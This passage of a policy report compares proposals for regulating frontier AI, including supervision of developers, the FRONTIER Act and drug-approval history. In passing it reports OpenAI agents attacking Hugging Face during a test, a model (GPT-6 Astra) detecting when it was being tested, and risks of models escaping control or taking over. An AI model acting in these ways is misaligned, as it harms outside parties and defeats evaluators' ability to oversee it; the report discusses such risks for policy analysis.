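Large companies can afford a review more easily than start-ups or university laboratories can, which is a reason for suspicion when the leading developers ask for testing laws. OpenAI did so in June, and Amodei did so in an essay that accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposal. A rule that covered only the most expensive models would spare most small firms, though it might still stop a large developer from publishing the open-weight models that small firms build on. Power may become concentrated even without licensing. Tegmark said that some signatories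 of the Statement on Superintelligence fear that a few people in San Francisco will control the whole economy.

### Competition with China

In the debate Ball called AI development a national security priority, and said it would be "a really big cost" for the United States to slow itself down while others did not. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the American lead at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. If China imposed no similar delay, a 90-day review like the one in Trump's draft order of May could use up that lead in public releases, and a 30-day review could use up a third to a half of it. But the developer could still use the model for research during the review, and so could the government if the developer allowed it.

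Tegmark replied that there are two races. In one, countries compete for economic and military dominance by building powerful tools they can control. In the other, which he called a "suicide race", they compete to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He favored competing in the first and staying out of the second. He expected China to do the same, because the Communist Party would not allow a company to build something that might overthrow it.

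Tegmark's evidence was an anecdote from Elon Musk, who told him he had given senior Chinese officials this warning in 2023. Tegmark said that China brought in its first AI regulations within a month, but China had regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. The argument about the party's interests is plausible without the story, but it doesn't explain how the US government could separate the two races. A model that writes software and designs experiments is a useful tool, and a company would also use it to build superintelligence.

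This argument matters less to Ball than to many people in Washington. He told Tegmark that Chinese dominance would be bad but was not his nightmare. By September 2026 he had rejected the idea of a race. He called it madness to race to build machines that are smarter than people and behave unpredictably, and asked why he should envy another country for building them sooner.

### How much the probabilities explain

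Shapira thought that Ball's and Tegmark's policies followed from their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Ball's estimate was 0.01 per cent, which Shapira later gave as 0.1 per cent, and Tegmark's was over 90 per cent. Shapira suggested that they would have proposed very similar policies if both had said something between 25 and 40 per cent.

Tegmark and Ball gave very different reasons for their widely differing numbers. Tegmark cited his work with three MIT students, in which a popular plan for controlling superintelligence failed 92 per cent of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Ball offered no calculation, but he had told 80,000 Hours that violent conquest is costly, that an AI seeking power would do better by creating wealth, and that connecting AI to the physical world will take many years.

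The estimates explain why Tegmark would sacrifice a lot to prevent a disaster and Ball would not, but they don't explain why Ball rejects a test that takes little effort. If an AI takeover killed a billion people, a probability of 0.01 per cent would still mean 100,000 deaths on average, enough to justify a modest precaution that worked. Ball imagined a law under which the Supreme Court would vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support it, but the outcome wouldn't worry him, because he expected the court to favour release by nine votes to none. He worried that a real regulator would go on to ask about jobs and other harms. Someone who thought catastrophe quite likely could share that prediction about politics. Kapoor and Narayanan also oppose licensing, and their founding essay puts no numbers on its forecasts.

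### Whether Ball changed his mind

Ball was worried about misuse before 2026 and had proposed private oversight by early 2025, but his tone became more urgent after the government withdrew Anthropic's models. In *Leviathan Waking* (June 2026), he imagined a country that had boasted of not licensing drugs and then banned one indefinitely after a few patients went to hospital. He called its original system "implausibly laissez-faire" and its new one incomprehensibly strict, and said he saw the dispute over Fable 5 the same way.

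Ten days later he wrote that the administration was right to think something must be done about catastrophic risk. He no longer wanted to wait for standards to form gradually. He wanted outside auditors to start checking the largest developers in the next 6 to 18 months, and he was willing to consider making the auditors' certificates compulsory.

In a Harvard lecture in October, Dean Ball attacked what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture, reports that he considered limiting some knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalizing the industry. If that is accurate,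 it fits badly with his June warning about narrow access. He still preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which he feared would drive dangerous work underground.

So Ball became more worried about losing control of AI and gave up the idea of a race, though he did not revise his estimate of 0.01 per cent in these statements. He still did not support approving models one at a time. His new job doesn't explain that position. In July 2025, almost a year before OpenAI hired him, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models.

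## The case for supervising developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal belongs to a third position in the debate. Supporters of this position want outsiders to watch each large developer continuously, and most want the government to have the power to stop a dangerous model. But a supervised company would not need permission for each launch.

Bank supervision works much like this. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies monitor the largest American banks all year. They read internal documents, question managers and can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, but they don't approve each loan. The comparison is imperfect, because a bank needs a permit, called a charter, before it can open, and none of the main American proposals would require an AI company to get one.

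### Why watch the company

Developers retrain a model after launch, connect it to new tools and adjust its safeguards, sometimes within weeks. An authority that approves models would have to review each change, which is slow, or let its approval go out of date. A supervisor would instead examine procedures that change more slowly than the models, such as how the company tests its models, who can halt a launch and what happens after an accident.

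Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted this approach in several states. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," he said in a Fathom statement (2026). He wants the government to license competing independent evaluators, let them improve their methods as the science advances, and revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable.

Supervision can also cover internal use, including tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. A supervisor could have asked OpenAI beforehand how well the test environment was sealed.

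However, a company can follow good procedures and still build a dangerous model. If GPT-6 Astra could often detect that it was being tested, a well-run testing programme might have missed the same problems as a careless one. Approval has this weakness too, since the authority would rely on similar tests.

### Five designs

Illinois and California have passed laws that use outside auditors, and three federal proposals would add a way to stop a model.

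| Design | Who is covered | What must be shown, and to whom | What lets the government stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Compliance, to an outside auditor every year from 2028 | No emergency power; the attorney general can seek fines |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | AI auditors | Competence and independence, to a state agency | Nothing |
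| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for larger ones | For the largest, adequate safeguards, to a licensed evaluator at least every six months | An order from the commerce secretary, who must find an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft (unpublished in mid-September) | Developers of the most advanced models | Reasonable precautions, perhaps to the commerce secretary on request | A decision that the model is unsafe, which the company can challenge in court |
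| Anthropic's draft (private) | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Safety tests and plans, with regular reviews by registered evaluators | A federal judge's order, which only the Commerce Department can request |

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks compliance, not whether the company's precautions are good enough, so a company could pass by following a weak safety framework.

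The Illinois law covers developers' internal use of models as well as their launch. Developers must send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from that internal use, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it puts lives in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

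California's two laws, both signed on 9 September, regulate the auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 gives a state agency until 2028 to decide how it will designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire a designated auditor to operate, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

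SB 813 gives developers only a weak reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court may consider an audit that met the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Ball proposed a much stronger incentive, legal protection for companies that pass. The law might matter more outside California, because the specialists it designates could also carry out the audits that Illinois requires.

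### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed of the federal proposals on 23 July. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers:

- **Every frontier developer**, meaning any that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, must publish a safety report no later than launch and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
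- **Large developers**, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it.
- **Very large developers**, which have spent at least $10 billion on AI and taken in more than $5 billion over three years, must also hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

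The licensed evaluator goes further than the Illinois auditor because it must judge whether the company's precautions are strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to Geoffrey Hinton's test of whether a model does more good than harm, but it counts only catastrophic harms, and the company can launch without waiting for the judgment. The evaluator reports to the company and the government at the same time. If it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell both within seven days.

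The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An evaluator that finds such a risk imminent must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, launch or internal use.

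No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause responds to improvised action like the government's against Anthropic in June. A company would get written reasons, deadlines and a route to court. But the clause might not have stopped the June order, because it applies only when officials act substantially on the grounds of catastrophic risk, and an official could try to avoid it by citing espionage or trade policy.

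The bill's ban on new state rules would also prevent states from requiring a certification or "other approval" for catastrophic risk before a developer releases a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the ban is meant to override. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, federal audits could therefore replace Illinois's before the first Illinois audit was finished.

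### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Three senators are negotiating a bill that would place one on AI developers: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of some models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

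Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable precautions. That would put part of the burden of proof on the company before anyone was hurt. How close this comes to pre-launch approval depends on when the secretary could ask and what would happen if the proof were inadequate. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

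Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft uses the same limits as the FRONTIER Act: more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger must be foreseeable and near, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

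The two bills differ mainly in who makes the first decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can stop a model and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington first. Anthropic has an interest in requiring this step, since Commerce removed two of its models in June without going to court, but the safeguard is useful to its competitors too. It need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency.

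### One risky model under both systems

Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model on 1 March. Without its safeguards, the model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus. The safeguards have blocked that help in every test so far, but nobody has shown that a determined user couldn't get past them.

Under pre-launch approval, the developer has to convince the authority that the safeguards will hold, and the authority can block a launch without proving that the model is dangerous. If the developer submits its evidence on 1 March and the review takes 90 days, the model can't launch before 30 May. While the evidence remains inconclusive, the model stays off the market and the developer bears the cost of the delay.

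Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes its report on 1 March and launches the same day. Suppose the licensed evaluator gets past the safeguards on 10 March and decides the risk is imminent. It has until 13 March to alert the commerce secretary, who issues a provisional order on 15 March. Normally the secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent to wait.

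The developer has until 25 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 24 April. The Commerce Department must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If the secretary has not issued a final order by 29 April, 45 days after the provisional one, the model can go back on sale. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

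So if the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays off the market under approval but eventually returns to it under the emergency power, which also leaves the public exposed for two weeks in March. For an open-weight model those two weeks could be decisive, because the order would not bind someone unconnected to the company who had already downloaded it.

The government's burden is lighter than it sounds. The secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, runs the hearing on the secretary's own order. No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. The judge can then overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A developer could therefore lose a model for 45 days without a judge considering whether the danger was real. That is much of the period in which Ball says companies recover their costs.

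The secretary can also act before a launch. If the evaluator had found the weakness in February, while the developer was using the model internally, Commerce could have stopped it before any customer had access. The emergency power works more like a veto if the evaluator looks before launch and more like a recall if it looks afterward, but the bill doesn't require a review before each launch.

### Too late, or the first step to licensing

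Supporters of approval object that an emergency power takes effect too late. When Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft in June, a safety group said it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fathom welcomed the bill but also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

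The bill's text supports Fathom's complaint. A very large developer must answer its evaluator's recommendations within 14 days, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether the answer is adequate. But the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to follow the recommendations. The government would know about a serious weakness but might have little power to act on it until the danger became an emergency.

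Bank supervision has failed in this way. Federal Reserve supervisors identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Fed's review found that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Depositors got their money back because the government stepped in, but no government could reverse a pandemic that an AI model had helped cause.

However, the secretary might be able to use this power earlier than Fathom fears. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is not close. A cautious secretary could use that reading to stop the model in the example before launch, and a court would have to decide whether Congress intended it.

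That possibility raises the opposite objection, that supervision will gradually turn into licensing. David Sacks had the same worry about voluntary reviews. The FRONTIER Act already forbids a large developer to develop, launch or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement now covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so filing it isn't a test of safety. But a later Congress could also require a favourable report from an evaluator, which would turn registration into a permit. Ball has said he would consider making auditors' certificates compulsory, which could have the same effect.

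The bill puts some limits on this. The Commerce Department could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so officials on their own could not extend the rules to smaller companies. They also could not reject a launch merely because the developer had failed to prove its model safe. Opponents can reasonably worry about what a future Congress would add, but that is a weaker objection than their objection to approval itself.

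### OpenAI's changing position

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. In May 2025, he told Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI.

In 2026 OpenAI again asked for compulsory rules. It called for mandatory testing in June and, like Anthropic, supported the Illinois law, according to the Daily Herald. On 9 September it called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

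OpenAI's largest reversal was between 2023 and 2025. Its later positions don't necessarily contradict the 2025 testimony, because a company can accept compulsory tests and audits while opposing a regulator's veto over each launch. By 2026 OpenAI also had more to gain from a national law, since three states had passed laws on frontier AI that a federal one might replace. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before the September statement, so safety concerns and self-interest could both explain the change.

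### Before the new Congress

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December House vote on a combined package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

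Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but they will still need Republican help because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto whatever passes. In September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Other proposals will compete with the FRONTIER Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a federal programme to assess AI systems and say that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. As Crowell & Moring describe it, the secretary could use that power only after actual harm, whereas the FRONTIER Act would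 allow earlier intervention.

Outside audits may have the best chance of becoming federal law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already support them. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press in December that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Illinois will begin requiring audits in January 2028 unless a federal law overrides the requirement.

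## How drug approval works and what it costs

The FDA has reviewed the safety of new drugs since 1938, so its record is better evidence of what pre-launch approval achieves and costs than the record of any AI law.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals to answer "basic questions about safety", in the words of the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*. Before giving the compound to people, the company must send the FDA its animal results and a plan for human trials, and the agency decides whether the trials are reasonably safe to begin. Reviewers have 30 days to decide, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*. The FDA's control therefore starts when the drug could first hurt someone, years before it can be sold.

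Human trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, researchers look for toxic effects, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, enough to measure the benefit and detect fairly common side effects. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 50,000 will probably not appear until the drug is on sale.

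The company then applies for approval. FDA scientists review its data and the proposed label, which tells doctors what the drug treats, how much to give and what can go wrong. Companies pay fees towards the review, and in return the agency agrees to target times for finishing it. For a new compound, the target is generally ten months after the FDA accepts the application, or six if the drug could be a major improvement.

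Some drugs can qualify on less evidence. According to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, the agency may accept a "surrogate endpoint" if a disease is life-threatening and has no treatment. This is a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. For example, a trial might measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether patients live longer.

The FDA keeps monitoring a drug after approval because trials can't predict all its effects, and the manufacturer has to send regular safety updates. The agency can change the label, ask for more studies or take the drug off the market. But companies are slower to produce evidence once they are allowed to sell the drug. *An FDA for AI?*, by the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell, cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies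 they had promised.

Friends of Cancer Research, a patient advocacy group, estimates that a drug takes 8.5 years on average to get from early laboratory discovery to approval. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Companies abandon most of the others after disappointing trials and never apply for FDA approval.

Estimates of the cost per approved drug range from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion. The higher figure, which researchers at Tufts University published in 2016, includes the cost of failed drugs. Almost half of it is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. Companies would run some of those experiments anyway, so regulation accounts for only part of the $2.6 billion.

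### Thalidomide

The United States had 17 documented births of babies harmed by thalidomide, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Worldwide, the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children between 1957 and 1962 (Vargesson 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). Both figures are probably too low, since many affected pregnancies ended in miscarriage and doctors did not trace every case. But the FDA did not approve thalidomide for sale at the time, and no evidence supports a toll anywhere near the more than 100,000 American babies claimed in the debate between Tegmark and Ball.

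The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s. Companies sold it in 46 countries, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA as one of its few medical officers. She refused to approve it despite constant pressure from the company, according to *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, published by the FDA.

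Kelsey objected that Merrell's evidence for thalidomide was mostly anecdotal, and she was worried by reports of nerve damage in patients and by the lack of data on pregnancy. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, which doctors in Germany and Australia linked to it only in 1961. The case is good evidence for putting the burden of proof on the company. Kelsey could hold the drug back because Merrell had not shown that it was safe, whereas a court would have needed evidence of harm that nobody yet had.

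Merrell's behaviour also casts doubt on Tegmark's remark that the makers would not have sold the drug if they had known. In November 1961, Grünenthal told Merrell that it was withdrawing thalidomide in Germany because of suspected birth defects. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, Merrell passed the news to Kelsey but kept its application open until March 1962. It had given the drug to more than 1,200 American doctors for supposed clinical trials, but wrote to only 37 of them.

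Those doctors gave thalidomide to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The 17 births came from this group. Kelsey's refusal stopped only the sale of the drug, so it did not protect these women. An AI law that covered launch but not internal use and testing would have a similar gap.

The story is also weaker evidence for safety testing than it first appears. The Cato Institute (2024) notes that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the news arrived and might eventually have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who believe even the stricter 1962 law would not have kept the drug off the American market. Helen Taussig, the cardiologist who investigated the births in Germany and warned Kelsey about them, also thought the drug would have passed under American rules. The harm was hard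 to detect partly because mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys.

Kelsey's delay worked because women in other countries were already taking the drug, so evidence arrived while she waited. An AI authority could not rely on this. If it held back a model that nobody was using, it would learn about it only from tests. If another country released a similar model earlier, the first evidence might be a disaster that also reached the United States.

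### The law of 1962 and its price

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and misleading advertising since 1959, but his drug bill was close to failing when the *Washington Post* put the thalidomide story on its front page in July 1962. The story revived the bill. Both houses passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

Under the old law, a company could sell a drug if the FDA failed to act within 60 days. The new law required the FDA to approve the drug first. It also required informed consent from patients in trials, reports of serious side effects from companies, and regular factory inspections. Companies now had to tell the FDA in detail how they would run a trial, which addressed the way Merrell had distributed its pills.

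The largest change was that companies now had to prove a drug was effective as well as safe, by what the FDA calls "substantial evidence". This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The agency applied the test to older drugs too, and by the early 1970s it had judged about 600 medicines ineffective and forced them off the market.

Companies introduced an average of 42 new compounds a year from 1951 to 1962 but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, according to figures from the economist Sam Peltzman cited in teaching notes from Stanford University. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman tried to measure how much of this fall the law had caused. He used a statistical model of the drug market before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The model predicted 41 a year, according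 to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critical account of the agency.

Peltzman then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He found that the loss was much greater than the saving. The net effect was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on everything Americans spent on drugs.

Other economists complained of a "drug lag". By the mid-1970s, developing a drug took most of a decade, up from a couple of years, and American firms often introduced new medicines abroad first. The delay hurt patients as well as companies, because someone who needs a drug this year may die before it is approved.

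Policymakers gave these studies an "exceedingly chilly" reception, according to a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive. The essay also said there was no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approved drugs too readily or rejected too many. Critics had two reasonable objections to Peltzman's result. First, counting new drugs gives a major discovery the same weight as a slight variation on an old pill, though Peltzman did use expert ratings to estimate the drugs' value. Second, something besides the law might have reduced the number. After thalidomide, companies and doctors had reason to be more careful under any rules, and researchers may have already made many of the easier discoveries. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, though less steeply. So the law probably did keep useful drugs from patients, but Peltzman's estimate of the harm is uncertain.

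*Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, found that easier rules for generic drugs after 2017 increased competition and lowered prices, and that these gains outweighed a loss of innovation. It also found unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020. Both findings suggest that the FDA can be too slow. Mulligan also argued that a full account must include the untested, possibly unsafe or useless treatments people turn to when they can't get an approved one. The Covid vaccines still went through large trials, so their benefits support faster review rather than no review.

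Much of this evidence concerns a requirement to prove effectiveness, which Tegmark did not propose. Drug companies had needed to show the FDA evidence of safety since 1938, and by the late 1950s they were introducing new drugs at a record rate, with reviews that took about seven months. The number of new drugs fell steeply after a 1962 law also required proof of effectiveness. Peltzman's study is therefore a more serious warning about Hinton's test of whether a model does more good than harm than about the single requirement, which concerns one danger. However, the 1962 law also made the safety review stricter, so the effectiveness requirement may not account for the whole fall.

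### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a harmful product (a false approval) or reject a beneficial one (a false rejection). Stricter tests usually reduce false approvals but increase false rejections.

Suppose companies submit 100 products, of which 10 are harmful. The test stops 9 of the harmful ones but also rejects 18 of the 90 safe ones.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful products | 1 | 9 |
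| 90 safe products | 72 | 18 |

Without the test, all 100 would go on sale. The test keeps 9 harmful products and 18 safe ones off the market, so it is worth having if one harmful product does more than twice as much damage as one safe product does good.

This calculation leaves out the cost of testing all 100 products, and the products that companies never develop because testing is too expensive. Including either would make the test less attractive. But the calculation also treats a rejected product as lost forever. If the 18 rejected safe products were only delayed, and the delay reduced their value by a tenth, the test would be worthwhile once the harm from a harmful product exceeded a fifth of the benefit from a safe one.

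The result also depends on how rare the harmful products are. Suppose only 1 AI model in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe. Among 1,000 models, a test as accurate as the one above would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the dangerous one and would wrongly reject about 200 safe ones. The test would be worth using only if the catastrophe did at least 222 times as much harm as a safe model does good. A pandemic that killed millions would easily do that much harm, but an ordinary data breach would not. This again favours reviewing models only for catastrophic risks. However, the calculation assumes that the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, and nobody knows the real figure for a catastrophe that has never happened.

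The right balance can differ even among medicines. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug the FDA should accept for different diseases, and concluded that the agency is too strict about some drugs and too lenient about others. The usual limit is 2.5 per cent. They put the right limit at about 24 to 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, and slightly below 2.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

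Officials may not strike this balance even if they know what it is. Journalists can photograph the people harmed by a drug that should not have been approved, but patients who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them. Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for refusing to approve a drug, and an official who approves a useful one a year early would probably get much less attention. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to be cautious, because nobody could identify the disease that a delayed model would have helped to cure.

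### Where AI models differ from drugs

Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell define approval regulation as the power to make a company test its product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the company may go ahead. Each power strengthens the other, because a company tests more carefully when its sales depend on the results. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they have a lasting reason to keep the regulator's trust. The same should apply to AI developers, who also depend on new models for much of their income.

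Other conditions are harder to meet. Because a drug molecule is the same for every patient, reviewers can combine results from thousands of people. This would be harder with AI models, because developers and customers keep changing them after launch. This objection applies fully to the single requirement. Showing that a model can't bring down the government while it answers questions in a chat window does little to show that a thousand copies with internet access couldn't.

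The second problem is uncertainty. Reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they have good statistics on how often. Carpenter and Ezell describe worse situations, in which experts can list the possible harms but cannot estimate their probabilities, or cannot even list the harms. The single requirement avoids part of this problem because it specifies the harm in advance, but a model might still cause that harm in a way that no tester had imagined. Banks had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

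The first problem is worse for the single requirement than for most rules, because Tegmark asked for a quantitative case and there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate the risk. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of large samples and well-defined risks perhaps the most important obstacle to approval. An authority could measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a model's hacking ability, instead of its chance of seizing power, but this would offer only limited help. Medical researchers can check a surrogate against how long patients live, but an authority would have no record of AI takeovers to check hacking ability against.

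AI risks can also spread in ways that most drug risks do not. A drug that the FDA rejects normally does little harm while it sits unused, but a thief could copy a rejected AI model, and a rival might build something similar. A model that attacks computer networks can also hurt people who never chose to use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval would have to begin earlier, before a large training run or the operation of a large data centre. Tegmark's requirement would come too late to prevent such a theft. It also would not bind a foreign developer that kept its model out of the American market, even though that model could still threaten the US government.

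Enforcement would be easier while only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. An undeclared training run needs so much computing power that the operators of large data centres might notice it. If training became much cheaper, more developers could avoid the rules. Looser rules in one country would not necessarily weaken those in others. Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States, but it moved towards the American standard rather than the reverse.

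Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, and they point out that the FDA's system took most of a century to develop. Under the federal drug law of 1906, officials could remove a bad medicine only after it was on sale. Stronger rules came after scientists had developed better trials and statistics. Regulators could likewise learn what to test from lighter AI rules, such as reporting duties. That history supports Ball's preference for gradual standards. But Carpenter and Ezell add that the worst risks may call for strict rules from the start because a society may not be able to recover from them, which is also why Tegmark refused to wait.

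### The FDA's own problem with AI

The FDA already has to review some AI products, because software that diagnoses or treats patients can count as a medical device. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency doubts whether its existing methods will work for these devices. Reviewers normally test medical software on a representative sample of the inputs it will receive. Such testing may be impractical for a generative model because its possible inputs and answers are so varied.

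The agency suggested testing competence instead, an approach loosely inspired by how doctors are licensed. A medical school can't put every possible patient in front of a student, so it gives exams and then supervises the student's work. An AI device would have to pass benchmark tests, and the company would then confirm its performance in clinical use. The FDA would ask for more evidence when a device acts more independently or its mistakes would be more serious. A program that explains a test result to a doctor would pose less risk than one that changes a patient's treatment by itself.

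The FDA would examine the finished device as patients or doctors would use it, "not the foundation model standing alone" (a foundation model is a general model that other companies build products on). This approach is closer to Ball's idea of regulating uses than to the approval of frontier models that Tegmark and Hinton want. The agency also warned that device makers often have little information about the model inside their product, because another company built it. An authority that dealt directly with OpenAI or Anthropic could demand that information, so it might have an easier job than the FDA in this respect.

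Testing competence would still miss much of what the single requirement covers. An examination for doctors tests whether a candidate can do the job, while Tegmark's experts would need to know whether a model might use its abilities against the people it works for. GPT-6 Astra could often detect that it was being tested, so good behaviour in an examination would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Supervised practice might reveal more, and Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners was a step towards that. But a hospital can suspend one bad doctor and keep the others working, which would not work for a model because every copy has the same faults.

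## How restaurants and dangerous biology are licensed

Tegmark compared AI companies with drug makers, restaurants and laboratories that study dangerous germs. The rules for restaurants and laboratories mostly cover a place and the people who work there, so they are closer to permits than to drug approval.

### From building plans to a permit

The United States has no national restaurant permit. The FDA's *Food Code* (2022) is a model that state and local governments can adopt with or without changes. Utah's *R392-100 Food Service Sanitation Rule* (2016), for example, combines the 2013 edition with the state's own amendments.

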